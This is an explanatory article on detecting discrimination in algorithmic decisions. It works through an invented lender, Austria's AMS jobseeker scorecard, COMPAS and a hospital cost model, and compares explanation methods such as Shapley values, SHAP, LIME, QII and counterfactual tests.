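# Using explanations to find discrimination in a model's decisions

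## Discrimination, correlation and explanation: the basic ideas

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a treatment or bail. Such a model can disadvantage people of one race or sex even when it isn't given anyone's race or sex, because other facts about a person, such as an address or a job history, are often correlated with those traits. Researchers in explainable AI, a branch of computer science, try to show how a model reached its output. They took up this work partly to find discrimination, according to *From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025).

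### How a model comes to use a correlation

A feature is one piece of information that a model uses, such as income or postcode. The model takes one person's features and returns a score. A human decision-maker or a rule then turns the score into a decision, for instance by approving everyone above a cut-off.

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) distinguish two algorithms. The "screener" scores applicants, and the "trainer" produces the screener from records of past cases. People decide which past cases to include, which outcome the screener should predict (the target) and which features it may use. The trainer then looks for the weights that bring the scores as close as possible to the recorded outcomes, with little human judgement. For example, a trainer building a model for police hiring will ignore handedness if left-handed and right-handed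 officers have performed equally well in the past, but it will probably use whether an applicant has a degree if officers with degrees have performed better.

The trainer relies on correlation, so it cannot distinguish a feature that causes the outcome from one that merely accompanies it. In segregated American cities, race is correlated with neighbourhood and high school, and the trainer keeps whichever of these predicts best. A feature's presence in a model is therefore not evidence that it affects the outcome, and race may still play a part when the model leaves it out. The choice of target matters just as much, because a model that learns to predict whom managers hired in the past will also learn the managers' prejudices.

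### What the law forbids

A protected trait is a characteristic, such as race, sex, religion or age, on which the law forbids people to base certain decisions.

Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait or something that stands in for it. It covers more than prejudice. For example, Kleinberg and colleagues describe a firm that prefers men as managers because, according to its own figures, women leave sooner. This preference is unlawful even if the figures are right.

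Indirect discrimination, called disparate impact in the United States, occurs when a neutral rule burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended it. In the landmark case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a company required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule shut out a large share of its Black employees, and the Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* that this doctrine suits models better than disparate treatment does, because models in lending, medicine and criminal justice rarely take a protected trait as an input.

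American credit law has just moved the other way. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, published a rule under which the main statute on discrimination in lending no longer covers disparate impact. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a neutral criterion counts against a lender only if it stands in for a protected trait and someone designed or applied it intending to favour or disfavour people based on that trait. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that lenders can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and under some state laws. In October, two organisations sued to overturn the change, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), a press release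 from a legal centre that represents them.

### An invented lender

Imagine a lender with 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, where the groups differ in some protected trait. The lender's model uses two features. S is 1 for an applicant with a steady income and 0 for anyone else. N is 1 for a northern postcode and 0 for a southern one. Steady income holds for 60% of group A and 50% of group B. Northern postcodes are much more lopsided: 80% of group A have one, against 20% of group B. Within each group, income and postcode are independent of each other. The score is

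score = 50 + 20S + 10N

and the applicants fall out like this:

| Applicant | Score | Number in group A | Number in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income, northern postcode | 80 | 480 | 100 |
| Steady income, southern postcode | 70 | 120 | 400 |
| No steady income, northern postcode | 60 | 320 | 100 |
| No steady income, southern postcode | 50 | 80 | 400 |

A group gap is a difference between two groups in average score or in the rate of favourable decisions. The average score is 50 + 20 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 70 in group A and 50 + 20 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.2 = 62 in group B, a gap of 8 points. The gap in decisions depends on the lender's cut-off. With a cut-off of 80, the lender approves 48% of group A and 10% of group B. With a cut-off of 70, it approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B.

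The formula does not include group membership. Computer scientists call this design "fairness through unawareness", and Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, call it ineffective because the remaining features still encode the missing trait. A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that stands in for a protected trait. A first name on a résumé can be a proxy, and so can a browsing history in which no single page reveals much. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) gives surnames and occupations as further examples.

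Deleting the trait can also leave past mistreatment in place, because a model can reproduce it through other variables correlated with the trait. Suppose the lender trained its model on scores that loan officers had assigned by hand, and the officers had marked every group B applicant down by 10 points. The lender deleted the group column before training. In the north, one applicant in five belongs to group B, so the average mark-down is 2 points. In the south, four in five do, so the average is 8 points. A model trained on postcodes but not groups will therefore learn a northern bonus of about 6 points, although no officer considered postcodes. A mark-down of roughly 17 points would produce the bonus of 10 in the formula above.

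Ceccon and colleagues ran experiments along these lines on seven real datasets, five tables of personal records and two collections of medical images. They changed favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones for some members of the disadvantaged group, made proxies stronger or weaker, and removed members of the group from the training data. They then tested the models on unaltered data. Removing people did less damage than most researchers in the field had assumed, and far less than the combination of biased outcomes and proxies.

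Deleting a trait is sometimes worse than leaving it in. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a firm that predicts future sales from past sales and managers' ratings. The managers rate men sensibly but give every woman the lowest mark. A model without access to sex has to treat a low rating the same way for everyone, so it underestimates women's future sales. A model with access to sex and enough data would learn that the ratings are worthless for women and ignore them. The case is constructed, and they concede that access to the trait won't always help, but it shows that withholding sex from a model doesn't guarantee that the model won't discriminate.

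### Why a model might be easier to question than a person

This line of research rests on the hope that people can examine an algorithm in ways they can't examine each other. The main statement of this hope is by Kleinberg and colleagues. They start by noting that questioning people is an unreliable way to find discrimination, because some people who discriminate lie about it and others don't know they are doing it. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help a stranger when others are present, but their subjects kept denying that the others had made any difference, even when asked in every way the researchers could think of. Similarly, a loan officer who swears that race played no part in a decision may not know that it did.

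Researchers can partly get round this with a paired-input test, in which they present two cases that differ only in a signal of one trait and compare the responses. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago fictitious résumés that were identical apart from the name. Those with white-sounding names received 50% more call-backs than those with African-American-sounding names. This is good evidence about employers in general, but weak evidence about any one rejection. The US Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), when it refused to accept a racial pattern in Georgia's death sentences as proof of discrimination in one man's case.

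When a model makes the decisions, an investigator can test an individual decision for discrimination by resubmitting the same application with one feature changed. They can do this as often as needed, and the repetition won't affect the model's decisions. The investigator can also look up the target the builders chose, compare it with what the firm has rewarded in its staff over the years, and rerun the training to check whether anyone tampered with the result.

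Kleinberg and colleagues' argument depends on laws that make firms store the training data, the target and the model and hand them over for examination. Without such laws, they warn, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Vendors don't like to reveal how their products work. Some systems, such as those behind web search and online advertising, are retrained so often that nobody may have kept the version that made a particular decision.

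A paired-input test on group membership would find nothing wrong with the invented lender. If we relabel an application from group B as group A and resubmit it, the score stays the same, because the label is not an input. If we change the postcode, the score moves by 10 points. This experiment is easy to run and its result is exact, but someone has to think of changing the postcode, and a real model may have hundreds of features to try, alone and in combination. Much of the work on explanation methods aims to narrow that search.

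### Kinds of explanation

Anyone can read the lender's formula and work out every score by hand. Kleinberg and colleagues prefer experiments partly because, they say, nobody can tell what an algorithm will do by reading its code. That is right about computer programs in general, but not about this formula. Models simple enough for a person to follow directly are called readable. For other models, researchers build explanations afterwards, often by probing the model from outside or fitting a simpler model that imitates it. The boundary between the two groups is blurry. Fahimi and colleagues note that a deep decision tree is readable in principle but can still be too complicated to take in. An explanation built afterwards can be wrong about the model, a risk that readable models avoid because people can check the model itself.

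Explanations can also be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the whole model. For a group B applicant with a steady income and a southern postcode, who scores 70, a local explanation would be that the income raised the score by 20 points and that a northern postcode would have added 10 more. (Attribution scores, the best known of which are Shapley values, give each feature a number of this kind.) A global explanation would be the formula itself.

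Neither includes the fact that four-fifths of the northern applicants belong to group A. That fact is about the applicants, and an investigator needs data on their groups to find it. So someone could have a complete and correct explanation of this model and still not know that it produces a gap between the groups.

### Three questions

Arguments about a biased model involve three questions that need different evidence: whether the model relies on a feature, whether the feature stands in for a protected trait, and whether that reliance is wrongful. People often answer one of these and take the other two as settled.

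Whether a model relies on a feature depends on how the model behaves, and experiments can settle it, provided the investigator specifies which output they are testing. The lender's score clearly relies on the postcode. But with a cut-off of 70, its decisions don't, because everyone with a steady income reaches 70 and nobody else does, wherever they live. With a cut-off of 80, the postcode determines the decision for every applicant with a steady income.

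It is harder to tell whether a feature stands in for a trait, because nearly everything correlates a little with everything else. Steady income is slightly more common in group A, but few people would call it a proxy for that reason. Even a strong correlation does not prove that a feature is a proxy. The lender's northern bonus might come from loan officers who marked down group B, or it might equally come from a factory closure in the south, after which borrowers of both groups there fell behind on their payments. In the first case the bonus exists only because postcode reveals group, while in the second it would exist even if the two groups were spread evenly over the city. The formula and the applicants are identical in both cases. Researchers therefore distinguish proxy capacity, how well a feature reveals a trait, from proxy use, a model's actual reliance on the feature as a stand-in.

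Whether a difference in treatment is wrongful depends on law, ethics and what counts as a good reason for the decision. Jung and colleagues observe that American ZIP codes correlate strongly with race but may also contain information that a decision-maker can legitimately use. Their study of police searches shows that the measured disparity depends heavily on which information the analyst treats as legitimate. They analysed 2.2 million stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the White people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. When the researchers compared people who were alike in everything the officers recorded, the gap shrank to 3 or 4 percentage points. When they instead compared people with the same estimated risk of carrying a weapon, the gap grew to about 15 points.

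The two comparisons differ because officers recorded things like "furtive movements", which correlate with race but do little to predict whether someone has a weapon. Adjusting for such a feature means accepting it as a reason to frisk someone, just as adjusting for the diploma in *Griggs* would have hidden the rule that the employees were challenging. The estimates of risk are imperfect, since police learn whether someone has a weapon mostly by frisking them, but large gaps remained even when the researchers allowed for errors half as large as the overall rate at which frisks found weapons.

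People can disagree about what is wrong with a model even when it uses a protected trait openly and its data are accurate. Austria's public employment service designed a model to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work that gave negative weights to being a woman, having care duties and holding a non-European citizenship. The mathematician Paola Lopez, whose analysis Fahimi and colleagues adopt, interprets the lower predicted chances of women and foreigners as an accurate reflection of an unequal labour market. On that reading, there is no measurement error for engineers to fix, and the predictions could have been used to argue for giving those jobseekers more help. The design instead reserved support for people with a predicted chance between 25% and 66%, and excluded everyone below that range.

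## Reading the rule directly in simple models

The invented lender's formula is a scorecard, a model that gives each feature a fixed number of points, its weight, and adds them up. If a protected trait is one of the features, anyone with the scorecard can look up its weight and compare it with the others. Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), made this possible for its model of jobseekers by publishing documentation in October 2018.

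### The Austrian scorecard

The developers, Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, gave the model two targets. Short-term success meant at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and long-term success meant at least 180 days within two years. They printed the weights for predicting short-term success among people who had just registered and had a complete four-year record. Everyone starts with 0.10 points. These are some of the additions and deductions:

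| Characteristic | Weight |
|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Care duties | −0.15 |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 |
| Citizen of a non-EU country | −0.05 |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Completed apprenticeship | +0.28 |
| One earlier year with a spell of unemployment | +0.65 |
| In work for less than 75% of the past four years | −0.74 |
| Lives in a district of the fourth of five labour-market types | −0.83 |

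A formula then turns the total into a probability:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

A total of zero gives 50%. The reference person is an Austrian man under 30 with only compulsory schooling, a service occupation, a steady work record and none of the characteristics in the table. His total is 0.10 and his chance 52%. For a woman who matches him in everything else, the total is −0.04 and the chance 49%. If she also has care duties, her chance falls to 45%, and if she is a citizen of a non-EU country as well, it falls to 44%. Some other characteristics matter far more. If the man were over 50, his chance would be 35%, and if he were instead in a district of the fourth type, it would be 33%.

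Austria's ombud for equal treatment asked why young Austrian men were the reference group. AMS's *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019) correctly answered that any group would do. With women as the reference, the starting value would be −0.04, men would receive a bonus of 0.14, and every prediction would stay the same. A minus sign in a scorecard therefore means little by itself, and a reader should look at the difference between the sexes, which is the same whichever group is the reference.

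The weight for care duties applied only to women. A father with the same duties as the woman above would have kept his 52%. AMS said its regressions had found an effect of care duties on job chances among women but not among men. According to *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, by Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), the head of AMS defended such weights as a picture of the labour market's "harsh reality". The researchers object that the picture depends on what the designers chose to include. For example, AMS was allowed to collect data on how employers recruit, but the model used only data on jobseekers and their regions.

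### Who would have lost support

People whose short-term chance was above the 66% cut-off formed a high group, and those whose long-term chance was below the 25% cut-off formed a low group. AMS favoured the people in between because it believed that the high group would find work anyway and that expensive programmes did little for the low group. The high group would get light counselling and no long courses. AMS planned to offer the low group a choice between its own advisers and outside providers, and told the ombud that the outside providers would give them at least twice as much attention. But Allhutter and colleagues cite an audit report in which these services were described as meant to use fewer resources. According to the trade news site PPC Land, which summarised a later court ruling, the low group kept access to 90–95% of support measures but lost expensive specialised training.

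With these cut-offs, a negative weight could work in a woman's favour. The reference man with one earlier, short spell of unemployment has a total of 0.75 and a 68% chance, which puts him in the high group. A woman with the same record has a 65% chance and is placed in the middle group, which receives the support. At the lower cut-off, a deduction would work against her, but that cut-off applied to the long-term prediction, and the printed weights are for the short-term one. We therefore can't tell from the well-known −0.14 whether being a woman pushed people into the low group.

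Holl and colleagues put 39% of men and 21% of women in the high group at the start of unemployment, and 3% of men and 5% of women in the low group. The weight for women changes a prediction by at most 3.5 percentage points, so most of the 18-point gap in the high group probably comes from other features on which men and women differ, such as work history and occupation. Allhutter and colleagues raise a similar concern about district types, which could act as a proxy for ethnicity where minorities are concentrated in poor areas.

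AMS had 96 models, one for each combination of two targets, four kinds of work record and twelve lengths of unemployment, and the weights differed between models. In the models for long spells of unemployment, the weight for women became positive. AMS reported that, across all its clients, women were under-represented in the low group while older people and refugees were over-represented. Among people with complete records, the share in the low group rose from 4% at the start to 45% after a year and 65% after two years.

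In the model for young adults, the weight for women was +0.20. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, rebuilt that model and applied it to jobseekers under 25 who had registered in Vienna in 2014. Young women found work more often than young men, by 9 percentage points, but the model put them in the high-chance group more often by 19 points. Among people who did not find work, it also wrongly rated women as high-chance more often than men, again by 19 points, and those women would have missed out on support. The test covered only about 200 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, anyone who had read the one published scorecard would have expected the opposite error.

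Another problem with reading the weights is that the regression was only a simplified representation of the system AMS built. *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the working system sorted jobseekers into small subgroups that shared the same characteristics and used each subgroup's past success rate as the prediction. It had no single weight for women. To measure the effect of sex, an investigator would have to compare pairs of subgroups that differ only in sex, and AMS counted 29,000 subgroups that occurred in practice.

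AMS ran the system as a pilot from late 2018 and planned to make it standard across the country in 2021, but the data protection authority banned it in August 2020. After conflicting court rulings, the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban on 1 September 2025, finding that advisers could override the prediction and made the real decision (Eurofound, *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR*, 2025). The dispute was about data protection and automated decisions, so the ruling did not settle whether the weights were discriminatory. AMS had already deleted the system in autumn 2020, and its head, Johannes Kopf, said that it would not return (VOL.AT, *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*). He added that one would probably use AI today instead of regression.

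### Curves instead of weights

A single weight is a crude way to treat a feature like age. The Austrian scorecard cut age into three bands, so a person's predicted chance dropped on their fiftieth birthday and then stayed put until retirement. An additive model replaces each weight with a function:

score = f₁(age) + f₂(income) + f₃(postcode) + …

Each function can take any shape the data support, and a reader can draw it as a curve. To work out someone's score, the reader takes one height from each curve and adds the heights.

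A curve can reveal discrimination that a single weight would obscure. Suppose a lender's score doesn't change with age up to 60 and then falls by 15 points. A scorecard with a single weight for age would spread that drop across all adult ages, as a small penalty that grows with each year. The curve shows the drop at 60, so an investigator can ask what happens at that age and whether the lender had enough applicants over 60 to justify it, since a steep change based on only a few people may be noise.

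Someone reading these curves can miss discrimination for two reasons. First, when features are correlated, such as postcode and high school, the training process can assign their shared effect to either one, so a flat curve for postcode doesn't rule out discrimination. Second, a sum of separate curves cannot express a rule in which one feature changes the effect of another. The Austrian rule on care duties was such a rule, because it counted the duties only for women. The designers fitted it into a sum by defining the feature as zero for every man. Someone who read the weight for care duties without the definition would have missed that it was also a weight for sex.

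### A simplified copy of a closed model

When a model is secret, an outsider may fit a simple model to its outputs and read that instead. The best-known attempt concerned COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and fitted a regression to predict whether COMPAS had rated someone a medium or high risk. The regression used race, sex, age band, previous offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person reoffended within two years. Black defendants were 45% more likely to receive one of the higher ratings than white defendants who were alike on the other variables. COMPAS did not ask for a defendant's race, so many readers concluded that it used race indirectly.

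Rudin, Wang and Coker, in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), replied that the regression modeled the effect of age incorrectly. They plotted the same county's scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, reasoning that people with those scores have hardly any other risk factors. The lowest scores formed a curve that fell steeply among the young and flattened out at older ages, although the company had described its formula as linear in age. They then subtracted this curve from everyone's score, trained models to predict the remainder, and found that including race as an input made little difference.

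An error about age can turn into a finding about race. Suppose a secret rule adds 10 points for defendants aged 18 to 20, adds 6 for those aged 21 to 24, and ignores race. Among defendants under 25, a quarter of group A and three-quarters of group B are 18 to 20. Group A then averages 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7 points, and group B averages 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9. An analyst who puts everyone under 25 in one band can explain the 2-point difference only by group, so the analyst's copy of the rule will contain a 2-point penalty for belonging to group B that the original does not have. In Broward County, Black defendants were younger on average than white ones.

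Rudin and colleagues make the stronger argument about what the regression can prove, because a weight for race in a copy of COMPAS does not show that COMPAS itself uses race. But they had only some of the answers to the questionnaire of more than a hundred items that COMPAS draws on, and they concluded only that the scores need not depend on race except through age and criminal history. That leaves open whether it is fair to rely on a criminal record, which partly reflects whom the police choose to arrest.

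ProPublica also found, without using the regression, that COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. The company answered that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for both races. Both claims can be true, and mathematicians have since proved that an imperfect score generally can't make both measures equal across groups that reoffend at different rates.

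Both readings still circulate. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020), which Rudin co-wrote, describes ProPublica's findings as "not validated", while Achterhold and colleagues inferred as late as 2025 that race had played a crucial role in the scores. To offer a way out of the dispute, the 2020 study trained readable models, including additive ones, on criminal records from Florida and Kentucky. Several predicted reoffending as well as opaque models did and better than COMPAS. If courts used one of these, people could read its rule directly and wouldn't need a copy. Secrecy also causes problems beyond this dispute. Rudin and colleagues list people who had long criminal histories but low COMPAS scores for violence. Without the formula and the inputs, a defendant can't tell whether such a score reflects the rule or a clerk's typing error.

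### The wrong target

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports a fault in a commercial model that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for a programme of extra care for people with complex needs. Seeing the full rule would not have revealed the fault. The model did not use race. It used insurance records, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and past bills, to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically.

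The researchers had a separate record of how ill the patients were, which the model's users usually lack. They compared Black and white patients with the same score at one large hospital. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. This gap arose because about $1,800 less a year is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have worse access to care. The model predicted costs about equally well for both races. A reviewer who checked its features one by one, or who used attribution scores, would have found sensible predictors of cost with sensible weights.

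To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same features but different targets. Black patients made up 14% of the top 3% of scores when the target was cost, and 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. They also worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84%. A better-known result from the study, that the Black share of the programme would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, assumes that the hospital keeps swapping healthier white patients for sicker Black ones until those at the cut-off are equally ill, rather than changing the target.

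The argument over the weight for women overshadowed a related fault in the Austrian model. The model predicted who would find a job, but AMS needed to know whom a programme would help. Eppel and colleagues simulated how the model would have sorted people who were unemployed between 2014 and 2017, before it could influence anyone's support. Within each group, they compared participants with similar people who had not taken part. Wage subsidies and publicly created jobs did more for the low group than for the middle group. The results for training were mixed, and only courses from outside providers showed some sign of working better in the middle group. *Algorithmic Profiling*, from the same institute, concludes more cautiously that there is no systematic evidence of programmes working less well for people with low predicted chances. On either finding, AMS would have moved money away from the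 people with the worst prospects without the gain in efficiency that was supposed to justify it.

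## Scoring the inputs behind a single decision

Neural networks with millions of weights and models that add together hundreds of decision trees have no scorecard to look up, but people can still experiment on them. Many explanation methods automate these experiments. They withhold or change some of the inputs, record what happens to the output, and give each feature an attribution score, which measures how much the feature moved one output relative to a stated baseline.

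The invented lender is a good test because we know its formula: score = 50 + 20S + 10N, where S marks a steady income and N a northern postcode. An applicant from group B with a steady income and a southern postcode scores 70, and the average over all 2,000 applicants is 66. The attribution scores have to account for the 4-point difference.

### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture. Each partner's share is the amount by which the total rises when they join, averaged over every possible order in which the partners could join one at a time.

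For a model, the features take the place of the partners. Before we know anything about an applicant, our best guess at the score is the overall average. We then reveal the applicant's features one by one and credit each with the change in the expected score. A feature's credit depends on what we already knew when we revealed it, which is why the rule averages over all orders. In symbols, the Shapley value of feature i is

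φᵢ = Σ [k! (d − k − 1)! / d!] × [v(K ∪ {i}) − v(K)]

Here d is the number of features, K is a set of features that doesn't include i, and k is its size. The term v(K) is the output we expect when we know only the features in K. The sum runs over every possible K, and the fraction in front is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in K come before i.

Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. A feature that never changes the expected output gets zero, and two interchangeable features get the same value. If a model is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs. As *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) notes, no other way of dividing the credit has all these properties.

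The formula doesn't specify how to compute v(K). A model needs a value for every input, so someone has to decide what to substitute for the features treated as unknown. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this as often the most consequential choice in the calculation.

### Two sets of scores for one applicant

One option is to fill each gap with values from randomly chosen applicants, regardless of what we already know about this one. Over both groups, 55% of applicants have a steady income and 50% have a northern postcode. Revealing the steady income raises S from an average of 0.55 to 1, which adds 20 × (1 − 0.55) = 9 points. Revealing the southern postcode lowers N from an average of 0.5 to 0, which contributes 10 × (0 − 0.5) = −5 points. Group membership is not in the formula, so revealing it changes nothing. The scores are +9, −5 and 0, which add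 up to 4. The order doesn't matter here, because each input contributes the same number of points whenever we reveal it.

The other option is to average over the applicants who share the features we know. If we know only that someone has a steady income, we look at the 1,100 applicants with a steady income. Of these, 580 live in the north and score 80, and 520 live in the south and score 70, so the expected score is 75.27. The other expected scores come from the same table of applicants:

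| What we know | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 66 |
| Steady income | 75.27 |
| Southern postcode | 60.40 |
| Group B | 62 |
| Steady income, southern postcode | 70 |
| Steady income, group B | 72 |
| Southern postcode, group B | 60 |
| All three | 70 |

Three features can come in six orders, and this time the order matters:

| Order of revealing | Income | Postcode | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
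| Income, postcode, group | +9.27 | −5.27 | 0 |
| Income, group, postcode | +9.27 | −2.00 | −3.27 |
| Postcode, income, group | +9.60 | −5.60 | 0 |
| Postcode, group, income | +10.00 | −5.60 | −0.40 |
| Group, income, postcode | +10.00 | −2.00 | −4.00 |
| Group, postcode, income | +10.00 | −2.00 | −4.00 |
| Average | +9.69 | −3.75 | −1.95 |

These also add up to 4, within rounding, but now group membership has a score of −1.95 in a model that never receives it.

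Both calculations are right. The first describes how the model uses its inputs, and the model does not use group membership. The second describes how an observer should revise a forecast while learning about the applicant. An observer who learns only that the applicant belongs to group B should lower the forecast from 66 to 62, because most of group B lives in the south, but one who already knows the income and the postcode should not change it. The −1.95 is an average of the changes over such situations.

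An applicant from group A with the same income and postcode also scores 70, so the −1.95 isn't a penalty for belonging to group B. The second calculation nonetheless gives that applicant +2.05 for group membership. The −1.95 doesn't show that the lender uses postcode as a proxy for group either, since it would be the same if the northern bonus reflected only a factory closure in the south. The scores also depend on which columns the analyst includes. Leaving group out of the second calculation moves the postcode's score from −3.75 to −5.44, although the model hasn't changed.

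Someone who wants to know whether a model uses a trait directly should therefore replace features independently. Researchers disagree about whether this is the better choice in general. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), some like that averaging over similar people can credit a feature with indirect influence, while others find it paradoxical to credit an input that the model ignores. Averaging over similar people also requires a second model of how the features are related, which can be wrong. Independent replacement can produce impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and it is unclear whether a model's output for such a person means anything.

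*Causal Shapley Values* proposes a third option, setting the known features by intervention and letting the effects spread to whatever they cause. Suppose group membership influences both income and postcode, and nothing else connects the two. The scores are then +9.5 for income, −3.5 for postcode and −2 for group. This comes closer to what people mean when they ask how much belonging to group B has hurt an applicant. But it depends on a causal diagram that can't be confirmed from the table of applicants, and many people would dispute that one can intervene on a trait like race.

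### SHAP, LIME and Quantitative Input Influence

The number of possible sets K doubles with every added feature. Ten features give 1,024 sets and thirty give more than a billion, so software has to estimate Shapley values. The best-known package is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. Its general method samples some of the sets, replaces the features missing from each set with values from a sample of reference people, and runs the model on the results. It then fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients approximate the Shapley values. SHAP also has a faster method for models built from decision trees.

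SHAP's original justification used the average over similar people, but the software often replaces features independently as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that replacing features independently is the correct method, not averaging over similar people, and that researchers who changed SHAP to account for correlations made it worse. A reader of a SHAP report therefore needs to know which version produced it, especially if the report lists a protected trait that the model doesn't take as an input.

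LIME, published in 2016 by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, makes many slightly altered copies of one person's record, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. The linear model's weights are the explanation. For the invented lender, they would be close to 20 for income and 10 for postcode, so LIME would roughly recover the formula instead of dividing up the 4 points.

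Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick designed Quantitative Input Influence (2016) with discrimination in mind. One of their examples is a moving company that hires people who can lift heavy weights. Lifting ability is correlated with sex, so hiring will be correlated with both, but it matters legally which of the two the company's model uses. They separate them by replacing one input at a time with a random value from the population and measuring the change in some quantity of interest:

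influence of a feature = quantity with the real inputs − quantity with that feature replaced at random

The user chooses which quantity to explain, which can be a score, the chance of a favourable decision or a gap between groups, and this choice can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the cut-off is 80, so the lender rejects the same group B applicant. If we replace the postcode at random, the applicant gets the loan half the time, but if we replace the income at random, the applicant never gets it. The postcode therefore accounts for the rejection and the income has no influence on it, even though income had the larger Shapley value for the score. With a cut-off of 70, the lender approves the application. A random postcode then changes nothing, while a random income lowers the chance of approval from 100% to 55%.

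Replacing one feature at a time can also miss features that change a decision only in combination. An applicant with neither a steady income nor a northern postcode scores 50. If the cut-off is 80, changing either feature alone would not lead to approval, so both would have an influence of zero. Datta and colleagues therefore also replace features in sets, and use Shapley values to divide a set's influence among its members.

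### The smallest change that reverses a decision

A rejected applicant may care less about points than about what would have led to approval. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a person's features that reverses the decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell brought the idea into explainable AI in 2017. As State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, present their method, a computer searches for an altered record x′ that minimises

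λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the person's real record, f is the model, y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between the two records. The search raises λ until the model's output for x′ is close enough to y′. With a cut-off of 80, the explanation for our applicant is that a northern postcode would have led to approval.

According to *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020), a true counterfactual explanation can leave out important information because it mentions only some of the conditions behind a decision. Suppose a lender requires an income of 40,000 from group A and 50,000 from group B. It could truthfully tell a rejected group B applicant who earns 45,000 that another 5,000 would have been enough, without revealing that a group A applicant with the same income would have got the loan.

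An investigator can avoid this by testing whether a change of group would reverse the decision. In *PreCoF*, Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023) run this test on everyone who receives an unfavourable prediction. They train a model with the protected trait among its inputs, change only that trait, and count how many predictions flip in each direction. On data about young offenders in Catalonia, the model predicted that 28 foreigners in the test set would reoffend. Seven of them would have received the opposite prediction if they had been locals, while no local predicted to reoffend would have received the opposite prediction as a foreigner.

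The next step is to look for other features that disadvantage one group. This involves deleting the protected trait, retraining the model, and changing the remaining features one at a time, trying a range of typical values for each. A feature's PreCoF score is the share of rejected people in the protected group for whom such a change reverses the decision, minus the same share in the other group.

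In the paper's example, a rule fails any of ten invented pupils who went to School 2 or has a low IQ. The rule fails four girls and three boys. Changing the school would let all four girls pass but only one of the boys, so the school's PreCoF score is 4/4 − 1/3 = 2/3. Hobbies score zero because the rule doesn't use them, although they would come first in a ranking by correlation with gender.

The two tests can give opposite results. On real data about students' marks, the first test found three boys who would have got a better prediction as girls, but no girls who would have got a better one as boys. With gender deleted, the school input lowered predictions for girls, who more often attended the school with lower average marks. The model gave favourable predictions to girls less often than to boys, even though girls' real marks were higher.

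The invented lender with a cut-off of 80 would approve 400 of the 900 rejected applicants in group B (44%) and 120 of the 520 in group A (23%) if they had a northern postcode. The postcode's PreCoF score is therefore 21 percentage points, and the method correctly identifies it. But because the score is a difference, it can miss a far worse case. Suppose a lender approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south, and so approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. A northern postcode would help every rejected applicant in both groups, so the PreCoF score is 100% − 100% = 0. It is therefore useful to look at the two shares as well as the difference.

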